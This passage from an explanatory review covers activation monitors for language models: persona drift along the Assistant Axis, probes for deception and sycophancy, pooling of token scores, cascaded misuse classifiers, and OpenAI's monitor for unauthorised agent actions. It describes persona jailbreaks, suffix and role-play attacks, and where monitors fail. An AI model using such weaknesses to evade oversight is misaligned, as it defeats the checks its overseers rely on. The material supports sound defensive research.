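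The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Squared, those correlations mean that the projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. First replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it sometimes did, and among these the role made a large difference. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

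Even with a correlation of this size, an alarm based on distance from the Assistant can have many false positives, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model can play 100 characters. Sixty are close to the Assistant and give harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests. Thirty are far away but gentle, like the angel, and have a rate of 3%. Ten are far away and malicious, like the demon, and have a rate of 40%. The correlation between being far away and the rate of harmful answers is 0.44, within the range that Lu and colleagues found. If each character receives one harmful request, the model gives 6.1 harmful answers on average. An alarm that flags every answer from a distant character catches 4.9 of the harmful answers, a detection rate of 80%, but also flags 35.1 of the 93.9 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 37%.

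A high projection is therefore more informative than a low one. When the projection is high, harm is unlikely, at least from jailbreaks that work through a persona, whereas a low projection doesn't show which character has replaced the Assistant. Lu and colleagues similarly interpret their results to mean that leaving the Assistant persona allows the model to take on harmful traits but doesn't guarantee that it will.

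The test has two limits as evidence about drift. A system prompt moved the model in a single step, whereas drift happens over many turns without anyone assigning a role. The correlation is also with a rate averaged over 440 questions, which smooths out the differences between them, so predicting whether a particular reply will be harmful is harder.

### Is the reading only about the topic?

Therapy-like talk differs from coding in subject, vocabulary and tone, and the model's activations would reflect these differences even if its character stayed the same. Across 18,777 replies from real chats, all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues suppose that most of the rest concerns content and syntax. A projection onto one direction could easily pick up some of that variation.

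Lu and colleagues tested how well the user's words alone predict the projection. They used a small separate model to turn 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries, then used regression to predict the projection of the reply that followed each message. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's projection, but only 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before.

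The 10% figure might seem to show that something other than the message drives the movement, but a simple model gives the same figure without any such influence. Suppose that each message completely determines the position of the next reply, and that nothing accumulates. If the positions of successive replies have a correlation of *ρ*, the latest message then explains this share of the variation in the change:

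$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

With unrelated messages (*ρ* = 0) the share is one half, and with *ρ* = 0.8 it is 0.10. Conversations that stay on one subject would have a high *ρ*, so the two regression results would be expected if the reading simply followed the user's messages. The results don't rule out a gradual slide, because a user's messages also depend on what the model has said, and later messages would partly reflect the slide.

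One case study comes closer to separating a change in behaviour from a change of subject. A persona jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of insider-trading information, and its projection fell. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and how-to advice, and the projection rose back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time. The projection's recovery therefore coincided with a change in behaviour, not only a change of subject. But in the other half of the runs Qwen did not refuse, even though a monitor would have shown a normal reading just before the request.

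*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* measures the influence of topic directly in 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 27B, using components computed from personality traits instead of the Assistant Axis. With neutral users, topic category explained 53% to 64% of the variation in these readings. Creative writing and politics, for instance, were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. Other simulated users had a marked personality, such as ironic or diplomatic, and the model tended to mirror it. Readings with contrasting users differed by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant in 54% to 94% of topics. So the activations reflect more than the topic, but a monitor with one threshold for all conversations would mostly sort them by topic.

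Fiction is a likely source of false alarms. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the messages that lowered the projection included requests to write in a specific author's voice, which is ordinary work for a chatbot. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a direction much like the Assistant Axis as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true Assistant direction. The study adjusts individual features, which are small components that a sparse autoencoder separates out of a model's activations. Some features that had seemed to belong to other settings moved the model the same way along this scale as features active in role-play. This suggests that the difference between speaking as the Assistant and speaking as a character may rest partly on the same mechanisms as the difference between the Assistant and a story.

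One remedy is to compare each reading with the average for its topic. Ko and Geiping (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026) do this with text instead of activations. They had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, summarised each response numerically, and subtracted the average for its topic. Different models' responses still ended up in different regions, so topic alone can't explain the result. The same subtraction would work on projections. If therapy-like replies average 2 on the axis and coding replies average 6, a therapy-like reply at 1.5 and a coding reply at 5.5 are both 0.5 below normal. But if a model reliably drifts when a user is distressed, the drift becomes part of the therapy average, and the subtraction hides it.

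*AERIC*, the same-pass monitor for harmful dialogue, handles emotional conversations differently. According to the paper, a hazard score alone can flag too many replies that are emotionally intense but still appropriate. *AERIC* therefore adds a second score, trained on supportive, calming and suitably limited replies, so that the monitor also has evidence that a reply is appropriate.

### Directions for single traits

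The Assistant Axis reduces every departure from the default to one number, so it can't distinguish the angel persona from the demon persona. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, each represent one trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues obtained the vectors by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait with its activations when it was prompted to suppress that trait. They then used the vectors to predict and control personality changes caused by further training on narrow tasks.

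A monitor uses such a vector the same way it uses the axis. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages the activations at layer 20 over a response and takes the dot product with the trait's vector. It compares this number with another language model's 0-to-100 rating of how strongly the text expresses the trait, and with what the model did, such as how much money it shared. A vector for malice, for example, might separate the demon from the angel. But someone has to think of the trait beforehand, whereas the Assistant Axis can detect a departure that no one anticipated.

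Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested directions of this kind as detectors in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B. They built one direction from 8 deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and 7 honest ones, such as a fact-checker and a whistleblower, and another from 5 sycophantic characters and 5 critical ones. They used projections onto these directions to score responses, without training on any labelled examples of the behaviour. The responses came from five collections of deceptive and honest replies and five of sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones. The directions that transferred best were the difference between the two groups of characters and the first principal component, and Mahadik and Skapars call the transfer "non-trivial".

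They also trained some ordinary probes on full activations and others on just three numbers, the projections onto the leading persona components. The three-number probes did better on most pairs where training and test data came from different collections, but sometimes did worse when both came from the same one. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a monitor, which always runs on data unlike its training set. Sycophancy fell into two clusters, and probes trained on one transferred poorly to the other, so even a single trait may need more than one direction.

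These tests don't measure how well such a detector would work as an alarm. The test sets held between 22 and 201 examples, half of them harmless, so even in the largest, a single false alarm is a false positive rate of about 1%. The examples were also separate responses chosen for the behaviour, not conversations in which it gradually appeared.

### What the activations add to the text

If the latest user message predicts as much as 77% of the variation in the reading, software that reads only the user's messages could reproduce much of that variation. The rest might be information about the model's state that isn't in the user's words, or it might be noise. The personality-mirroring study checked its readings against features of the text and against a language model acting as a judge, and both supported them. This makes the readings more believable, but it also means the same shifts would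 have been visible in the text.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which a chatbot's activations and its replies seemed to disagree. People in this study talked to a chatbot while a display tracked its activations along traits such as empathy. One participant's chatbot wrote replies that read as supportive, but its empathy score was negative at every turn and dropped sharply at the sixth. The participant ignored the display and rated the chatbot as maximally empathetic. The study counts this rating as the largest possible error on that trait, which assumes that the activation score was right. The score may have detected a coldness that the wording concealed, or it may have been wrong and the participant may have judged the conversation correctly. Only later behaviour, such as the chatbot treating the user badly,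 could settle the question.

A detector that uses only text can do fairly well at a related task. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) compares each message a user sends to a coding agent with a list of short sentences describing good working habits and known mistakes. On real coding sessions labelled by a language model, it had an AUROC of 0.83. Wang, who works at the company that makes the software, defines drift as forgetting the user's instructions, repeating mistakes and inventing agreements that never happened. That is closer to carelessness than to a change of character, so the figure can't be compared with Lu and colleagues' results. The detector still sets a standard for activation monitors, because it works on commercial models whose activations users can't read.

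### Long coding sessions

Activations and text seem to give conflicting evidence about coding. The projections stayed in the Assistant's range, but most of the models in *ContextEcho* drifted.

Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions from 29 people. Most of the sessions were software work, and each had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. At chosen points they copied the session so far, gave the copy to a model, and asked it to set the task aside and answer a short question, such as what its favourite programming language is. They discarded the copy afterwards so the question couldn't affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how Assistant-like it was, and they calculated drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

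After filler, a model typically answers that it has no personal preferences, whereas after a real session it may answer "Python" and give reasons. In the main comparison, which used one session of 1,242 user turns, the gap averaged over 12 points ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Models of September 2026 still vary widely. In the larger set of sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1, and almost zero for GPT-6. On simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of 22 models showed no drift.

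The drift usually appeared early and then stopped growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the session. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a similar level by the fifth step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, while Claude Opus 4.1 never drifted. Shuffling the session, or replacing it with an unrelated one, changed the gap by less than 0.02, so the drift seems to depend on having real coding work in the context and hardly at all on the particular history. Lu and colleagues found something comparable in activations, where the model's position depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. Neither result fits a drift that builds gradually with each turn.

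The size of the drift depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but the averages of five different judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The differences between models were more reliable, as were simple counts that need no judge. For example, when Ding and colleagues asked for one command and nothing else, four Claude models broke the instruction 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler. This failure is a nuisance for software developers using the model, but it is much less serious than encouraging a delusion.

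Two of the models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B had consistent results, staying in range in one study and showing a gap of about zero in the other. Qwen 3 32B also stayed in range in the first, but in the second its average gap was 0.47, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions. Session length is unlikely to explain this difference, because drift tends to appear early. The timing of the measurements may explain it better. Lu and colleagues read the activations while the model was writing coding replies, and requests for bounded technical tasks keep the projection high. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask something personal. A monitor that read only the coding replies could therefore have normal readings throughout, even though the model would now answer a personal question differently. Other models also produced most of the material in the sessions, so Qwen may partly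 have been imitating their manner.

Ding and colleagues found that Qwen's projection on the Assistant Axis was lower after a stretch of a real session than in a fresh conversation, as expected. They then pushed the activations back along the axis at layer 32, using three increasing strengths. The projection recovered smoothly, but the answers did not become more Assistant-like, and their score fell by 0.24.

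This is weak evidence against the projection being the cause of this kind of drift. The study tested only one layer and a few strengths, whereas Lu and colleagues had to correct several layers at once before activation capping had a useful effect. It also didn't include a check for whether the pushing had made the text worse in general, which could lower the score by itself. The projection could still work as an alarm without being the cause, as long as it falls whenever behaviour changes, but the study doesn't report how regularly that happens.

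### Setting an alarm

Anthropic writes that monitoring activity along the axis can detect when a model begins to drift. No one appears to have published both detection and false positive rates for such a monitor. Lu and colleagues report average paths, correlations and individual cases, and list real-time monitoring as future work.

An alarm would need a threshold, and the only one they chose was the minimum for activation capping, which lies close to the default Assistant's mean projection. If ordinary Assistant replies are spread evenly around that mean, an alarm set at this minimum would go off for about half of them. Falling below the minimum matters less for capping, because an activation just under it receives only a tiny correction.

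The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using a smaller set of 30 roles and 50 questions. Two separate runs in English gave axes with a cosine of 0.969. The cosine between the English axis and those of other languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise can't account for much of this difference, since two runs in Swahili gave axes with a cosine of 0.886. The less text a language has on the web, the less its axis tends to resemble the English one. Chinese is an exception, with a cosine of only 0.621 even though it is one of the largest languages online.

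They then measured where the default Assistant lies on the English axis in each language. It was above the minimum for capping in English but below it in all 30 other languages, generally furthest below in those with the least text. An alarm set at that level would therefore flag the ordinary Assistant in those languages even when it had not drifted. The English direction still worked reasonably well in other languages. In a test on translated persona jailbreaks in nine languages, pushing Qwen away from the Assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than pushing along the English one. An operator might therefore use one direction for all languages, but would need ordinary conversations in each language to find the normal reading.

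## How are activation monitors built for live traffic?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published cascades in which a trained probe scores every conversation and passes only a few percent to a language model. The main engineering problems are combining thousands of token scores into one decision and keeping false alarms rare when nearly all the traffic is harmless.

### Combining token scores

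Like a monitor that uses the refusal direction or the Assistant Axis, a linear probe scores an activation with a dot product, but its weights come from training on labelled examples:

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b, \qquad \sigma(s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_j}}$$

Here *xⱼ* is the activation at token *j*, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the score to a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, 4 becomes 98%, and −1 becomes 27%.

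Mean pooling averages the scores of all *n* tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

A monitor that averages scores across all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. For example, if the ten tokens of a harmful passage score 4 and the other 9,990 tokens in the prompt score −1, the mean is −0.995, which is below an alarm threshold of 0. In a 20-token prompt, the same passage would bring the mean to 1.5 and trigger the alarm. This dilution is a practical problem for Gemini, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. When Kramár and colleagues tested a mean probe on attacks placed inside very long prompts, it missed 99% of them.

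An exponential moving average gives recent tokens more weight and gradually forgets older ones. The monitor then uses the highest value that the average reaches:

$$e_0 = 0, \qquad e_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,e_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j e_j$$

With *α* = 0.5, each new average is halfway between the previous average and the new score. In the example, the average stays near −1 until the harmful passage begins, then rises to 1.5, 2.75 and 3.375, and reaches 3.995 at the tenth harmful token. This peak depends on how close together the harmful tokens are, not on the length of the rest of the prompt. If the ten were scattered far apart, the average would never rise above 1.5.

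Attention pooling lets training decide which tokens should count. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a new list of numbers *yⱼ*. Each of *H* "heads" then has two learned vectors. One of them, *q*, determines how much weight a token gets, and the other, *v*, determines its score:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_h \cdot y_j)\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_h \cdot y_j)}$$

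This reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose a single head gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a difference of 5 in *q · y*). Ten harmful tokens in a prompt of 1,000 bring the weighted average to 2.0. With the same ten in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.35, because the combined weight of the harmless tokens now exceeds that of the harmful ones. A probe that works well on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones. The plain attention probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

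They designed MultiMax to avoid this. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Adding harmless text to a prompt can't lower its maximum token score but can raise it. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a monitor that uses the maximum flags about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 63% of harmless million-token prompts. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, one 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts.

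For further experiments, they selected a compromise probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window, then takes the highest of these averages. The table below compares the five methods on a 10,000-token prompt in which every token scores −1 except those in the column heading. The calculations use one attention head, the attention weights from the example above, and equal weights within the windows.

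| Method | Ten consecutive tokens at 4 | One stray token at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.995 | −0.9995 |
| Moving average, *α* = 0.5 | 3.995 | 1.5 |
| Attention pooling | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| MultiMax | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of ten tokens | 4 | −0.5 |

With the threshold at 0, only the last method both flags the passage and ignores the stray token. The moving average would also do this with a threshold of 2, but no threshold lets MultiMax separate the two cases. MultiMax's sensitivity to a single high score is sometimes useful, because an activation also carries information from earlier tokens, so its score can accurately reflect a whole passage.

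Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. The two designs they kept both rely on maxima like those in MultiMax. Changing the design made much more difference than changing the random initialisation. The gap between the best and the simplest design was about 13 times the typical gain from choosing the best of 100 initialisations.

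### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Google DeepMind's published probe reads only the user's input, so it has the whole prompt before the reply begins. Anthropic's probe also reads the reply and must produce a usable score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues chose to read both because a reply can look harmless without the request, and some harmful requests become recognisable only once the model starts to answer.

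Scoring during the reply makes training harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 200 harmless tokens, and then one becomes harmful while the other stays harmless. Ordinary training penalises the probe at every token for disagreeing with the exchange's label. The shared opening is labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other, but its activations are identical, so the probe does best by predicting a 50% chance of harm there. A probe that scores ordinary openings around 50% would be useless in practice, because a single alarm stops the rest of the reply.

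Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They first smooth the scores by averaging each one with those of the preceding tokens:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$$

They average scores over a window of *M* = 16 tokens, which worked better than much shorter or longer windows. If one token scores 9 and its 15 neighbours score −1, the average is −0.375, so the stray token doesn't raise an alarm at a threshold of 0. Once the probe is in use, they replace this window with an exponential moving average because it requires storing only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

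The second change weights the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe's smoothed score is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{s}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{s}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{s}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty *ℓ* is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probe's probability for the correct label. The constant *τ*, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Both sums start at the first token that has a full window.

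For example, three positions might have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3. At a score of −3, the penalty is 3.05 if the exchange is harmful and 0.05 if it is harmless. At a score of 3, these penalties are swapped. The positions' weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995.

| Label of the exchange | Plain average of the penalties | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

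With the weighting, the probe is penalized very little for giving low scores to the opening of an exchange that later turns harmful, as long as it gives a high score somewhere. For a harmless exchange, one confident mistake accounts for most of the penalty, much as one false alarm in use would block the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that each change lowered the attack success rate on its own and that using both lowered it most. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety research, leaving out either change roughly tripled the attack success rate.

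Kramár and colleagues point out that attention pooling needn't take much computation on a growing text, even though every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Each head computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, so the software can keep two running totals per head and update them as tokens arrive.

### Training data and thresholds

A probe can learn only the distinctions that its training labels contain. Cunningham and colleagues took the labels for Anthropic's probe from a Constitutional Classifier, a language model trained on synthetic conversations generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifier assigned each exchange a probability of being harmful, and the researchers trained the probe to reproduce that probability. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not help. The resulting probe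 approximates the text classifier and uses less compute, but it can inherit the classifier's mistakes.

Harmful requests about cyberattacks resemble ordinary security work, so Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their monitors on "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks. An example is a question about how intruders exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. They also included conversations that move through security topics over several turns without becoming malicious.

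Storing the activations is a large part of the work. If each activation has 8,192 entries of two bytes, a prompt of a million tokens produces about 16 gigabytes at a single layer. Kramár and colleagues found that training on such prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' fast memory. They preferred to train on short prompts and choose a pooling method that still works on long ones. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to fetch stored ones, and they trained many versions of the probe on each fresh batch.

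Setting a threshold also requires deciding which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary traffic, 5 on the share of missed attacks, and 2 on the false positive rate for hard negatives. Under these weights, cutting the false positive rate on ordinary traffic by one percentage point justified missing almost ten percentage points more of the attacks in one attack set. The low weight on hard negatives also gives security professionals less protection from false positives than other users. These weights are a policy choice, and an operator who mainly feared a rare catastrophe would choose different ones.

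### What a probe costs

Reading all layers of a model takes one multiplication and one addition per entry of each activation. Cunningham and colleagues work through the case of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

A separate classifier has to process the text from the beginning. Even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token (two per parameter), about 21,000 times as many as the activation monitor. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as classifying the same prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model.

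These figures don't include the engineering work. The software that serves the model has to pass activations to the probe at every token, keep the scores for each conversation, and stop a reply when the final score crosses the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in this kind of infrastructure could be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

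With a probe this cheap, almost the entire cost of a cascade comes from its second stage:

$$\text{cost per conversation} \approx C_{\text{probe}} + p \times C_{\text{second}}$$

where *p* is the share of conversations that the first stage passes on. Anthropic's figures fit this closely. Its previous cascade had a small language model as the first stage and a larger one as the second, and cost 27.8% as much as an older system with separate classifiers for requests and replies. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that cost, and passed on about 10% of traffic. Replacing it with a probe leaves the second stage's share, about 6.4%. Passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% then brings the cost to 3.5% of the older system's, which is the figure that Cunningham and colleagues report.

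The original 2025 Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the older system in this comparison added a similar amount, the new one adds roughly 0.8%.

### The two published designs

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Text covered | Request and reply | Request only |
| Layers | All | One in the middle |
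| Second stage | A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a fixed instruction |
| Share passed on | About 5.5% of live traffic | About 8% of cases in an experiment |
| Final decision in those cases | Weighted sum of both scores | Language model alone |

In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange but can't block one by itself. If the probe's score is below a threshold, the reply continues. If it is above, the second-stage classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

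$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the system blocks replies with a final score above 0. A classifier score of −2 gives a final score of 0.75, so the system blocks the reply even though the classifier's score is below 0. A classifier score of −4 gives a final score of −0.15, so the reply continues.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision is useful because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank exchanges than two text classifiers did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the probe uses signals that text classifiers miss. The lower agreement could also arise because the probe is a different and much simpler kind of classifier. In either case, adding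 the two scores helps the cascade because independent mistakes partly cancel.

Anthropic measured these rates in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without affecting it, using traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. But Anthropic's more recent version of that older design flagged 0.073%, and two intermediate systems without probes flagged 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic measured the rates at different times and on different models, so the small differences mean little. The probe did clearly reduce the computation needed. By itself, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, which is a reason not to let it block replies alone.

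Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f_{\text{probe}} \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_{\text{probe}} < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f_{\text{probe}} \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

In this cascade, the probe can clear or flag a prompt on its own, and the language model decides only the cases in between. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Passing on more cases eventually made the results worse, presumably because the probe's most confident verdicts were more reliable than Flash's. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

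The error bars on these results overlap for most settings, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The 8% is a setting from an experiment, and Kramár and colleagues don't report what share of cases the probes now running in Gemini pass on.

### Base rates

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the detection rate *D*, the false positive rate *F*, and the share of conversations that are harmful, *h*:

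$$\text{precision} = \frac{D\,h}{D\,h + F\,(1-h)}$$

As an illustration, suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful and a monitor detects 90% of them.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |

Detecting all 100 harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1% would raise precision only to 1.0%. Precision rises far more when the false positive rate falls or when a larger share of conversations is harmful. If 1,000 of the million conversations were harmful, the monitor in the second row would have a precision of 64%.

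A cascade can tolerate a crude first stage because the second stage checks whatever the first one flags. At Anthropic's rates, the probe would send about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, and the system would refuse 500. If the probe alone blocked every exchange it flagged, it would interrupt one in 18. The 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured includes correct alarms as well as false ones, so it is an upper limit on how many harmless requests the system would refuse. It doesn't give the precision, because no one knows how many of the exchanges were really harmful.

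Whether a precision of 15% is acceptable depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Blocking the reply would wrongly deny one to about 500 people per million, which an operator might accept for questions about weapons. If the operator suspended an account after each alarm, most of the people punished would be innocent.

### An alternative without a probe

Anthropic has also deployed a monitor that has no activation classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. The software appends a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Unlike a probe, Claude can also give a one-sentence reason.

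Self-assessment takes little extra computation for a related reason. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache, so it can assess the conversation without processing it again. A separate language model would have to process the conversation from the first word. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an assessment takes about ten tokens of output and adds less than 2% to the computation. Ten tokens are too few for a written reason, so presumably Claude doesn't write one every time.

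On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another language model, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. The method also needs a capable model. 凤凰网 describes a comparison of four model sizes in which the detection rate, at the same false positive rate, rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

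Anthropic groups the flags from self-assessment by organisation every night, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. It doesn't use self-assessment to block replies. A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for that, and 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment performed poorly as a real-time block, partly because attackers could see what it caught and try again.

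Grouping flags by account can reduce the number of innocent users selected for review. Suppose 50,000 innocent accounts each have 20 conversations in a day. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 10,000 of the million conversations get a false flag. If errors are independent, the chance that an account gets three or more is only 0.1%, so a rule that requires three flags would select about 50 innocent accounts. An account that sends 20 harmful requests would almost certainly be selected. However, errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since someone who researches computer security may get false flags all day. The rule would also miss anyone who needs only one harmful answer.

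Anthropic's self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, according to 凤凰网. Zhang and colleagues write that since it came into use in June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A probe can score every token in time to stop a reply, while self-assessment gives a fuller judgment after the reply is complete.

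### Monitoring the model instead of the user

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use activation probes to look for harmful content that a user is trying to obtain. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that instead monitors the company's internal use of its models for misalignment and unauthorised actions by AI agents. Activation probes are the first layer, called "Layer 0". They are followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and a response by people.

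The forum post *Rogue AI Agents* adds that OpenAI's probes read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass on signals that look concerning. This system uses the same principle as the other two but has more stages. It suits agents especially well because they may generate an enormous amount of text that no person reads.

The post also raises the general objection that finding a meaningful signal in a model's activations doesn't prove that the signal improves safety more than watching the model's behaviour would. The comparisons by Oldfield and colleagues give this objection some support, because the original activations added little, but it applies less to the first stage of a cascade, where a probe's main advantage is that it uses little compute.

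Persona drift is not the stated target of any of these three systems. A probe trained on conversations about weapons would not be expected to flag a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, because such a conversation counts as harmless under its training labels. OpenAI's system comes closer, because it monitors the model's own conduct. But an agent can exceed its permissions while still writing exactly like the usual Assistant, and drift into another character need not involve any unauthorised action.

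A drift monitor would add little computation. In a model with 8,192 entries per activation, projecting an activation onto the Assistant Axis would take about 16,000 operations per token. Computing the axis doesn't require labelled examples of drift, but choosing a threshold does. A developer can test a weapons probe against thousands of exchanges that experts or other classifiers have labelled as harmful. For drift, someone would first have to decide which departures from the usual Assistant character should trigger an alarm, then label enough real conversations to estimate how often each kind occurs.

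## How well do the monitors detect attacks that were not designed to evade them?

The best activation monitors flag most jailbreaks in fixed collections of known attacks, often more than 95% of a given type. The same monitor can do much worse on another type of attack or in another model, and papers report detection rates at very different false positive rates.

Most of the tests use a few types of attack. An optimised suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that is produced by an automated search and placed after the request. AutoDAN prompts also come from an automated search but read like ordinary prose. A forced opening supplies the first words of the model's reply. Role-play prompts give the model a character to play. Other attacks use a cipher, another language, a story around the request, or a conversation that becomes harmful over several turns.

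Two studies use kinds of monitor not yet described. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six signals based on how a model spreads its attention and how sure it is of its next word. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) reduced each prompt's activations to 20 numbers, called tensor factors, and trained a classifier on them. When a table row lists several models, the results are in the same order unless the row gives an average.

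| Monitor | Monitored model | Attack type | False positive rate at the threshold | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALO | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Optimised suffix | 10% on XSTest | 88.3%, 96.5%, 85.4% |
| SALO | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Forced opening | 10% on XSTest | 99.4%, 99.4%, 98.8% |
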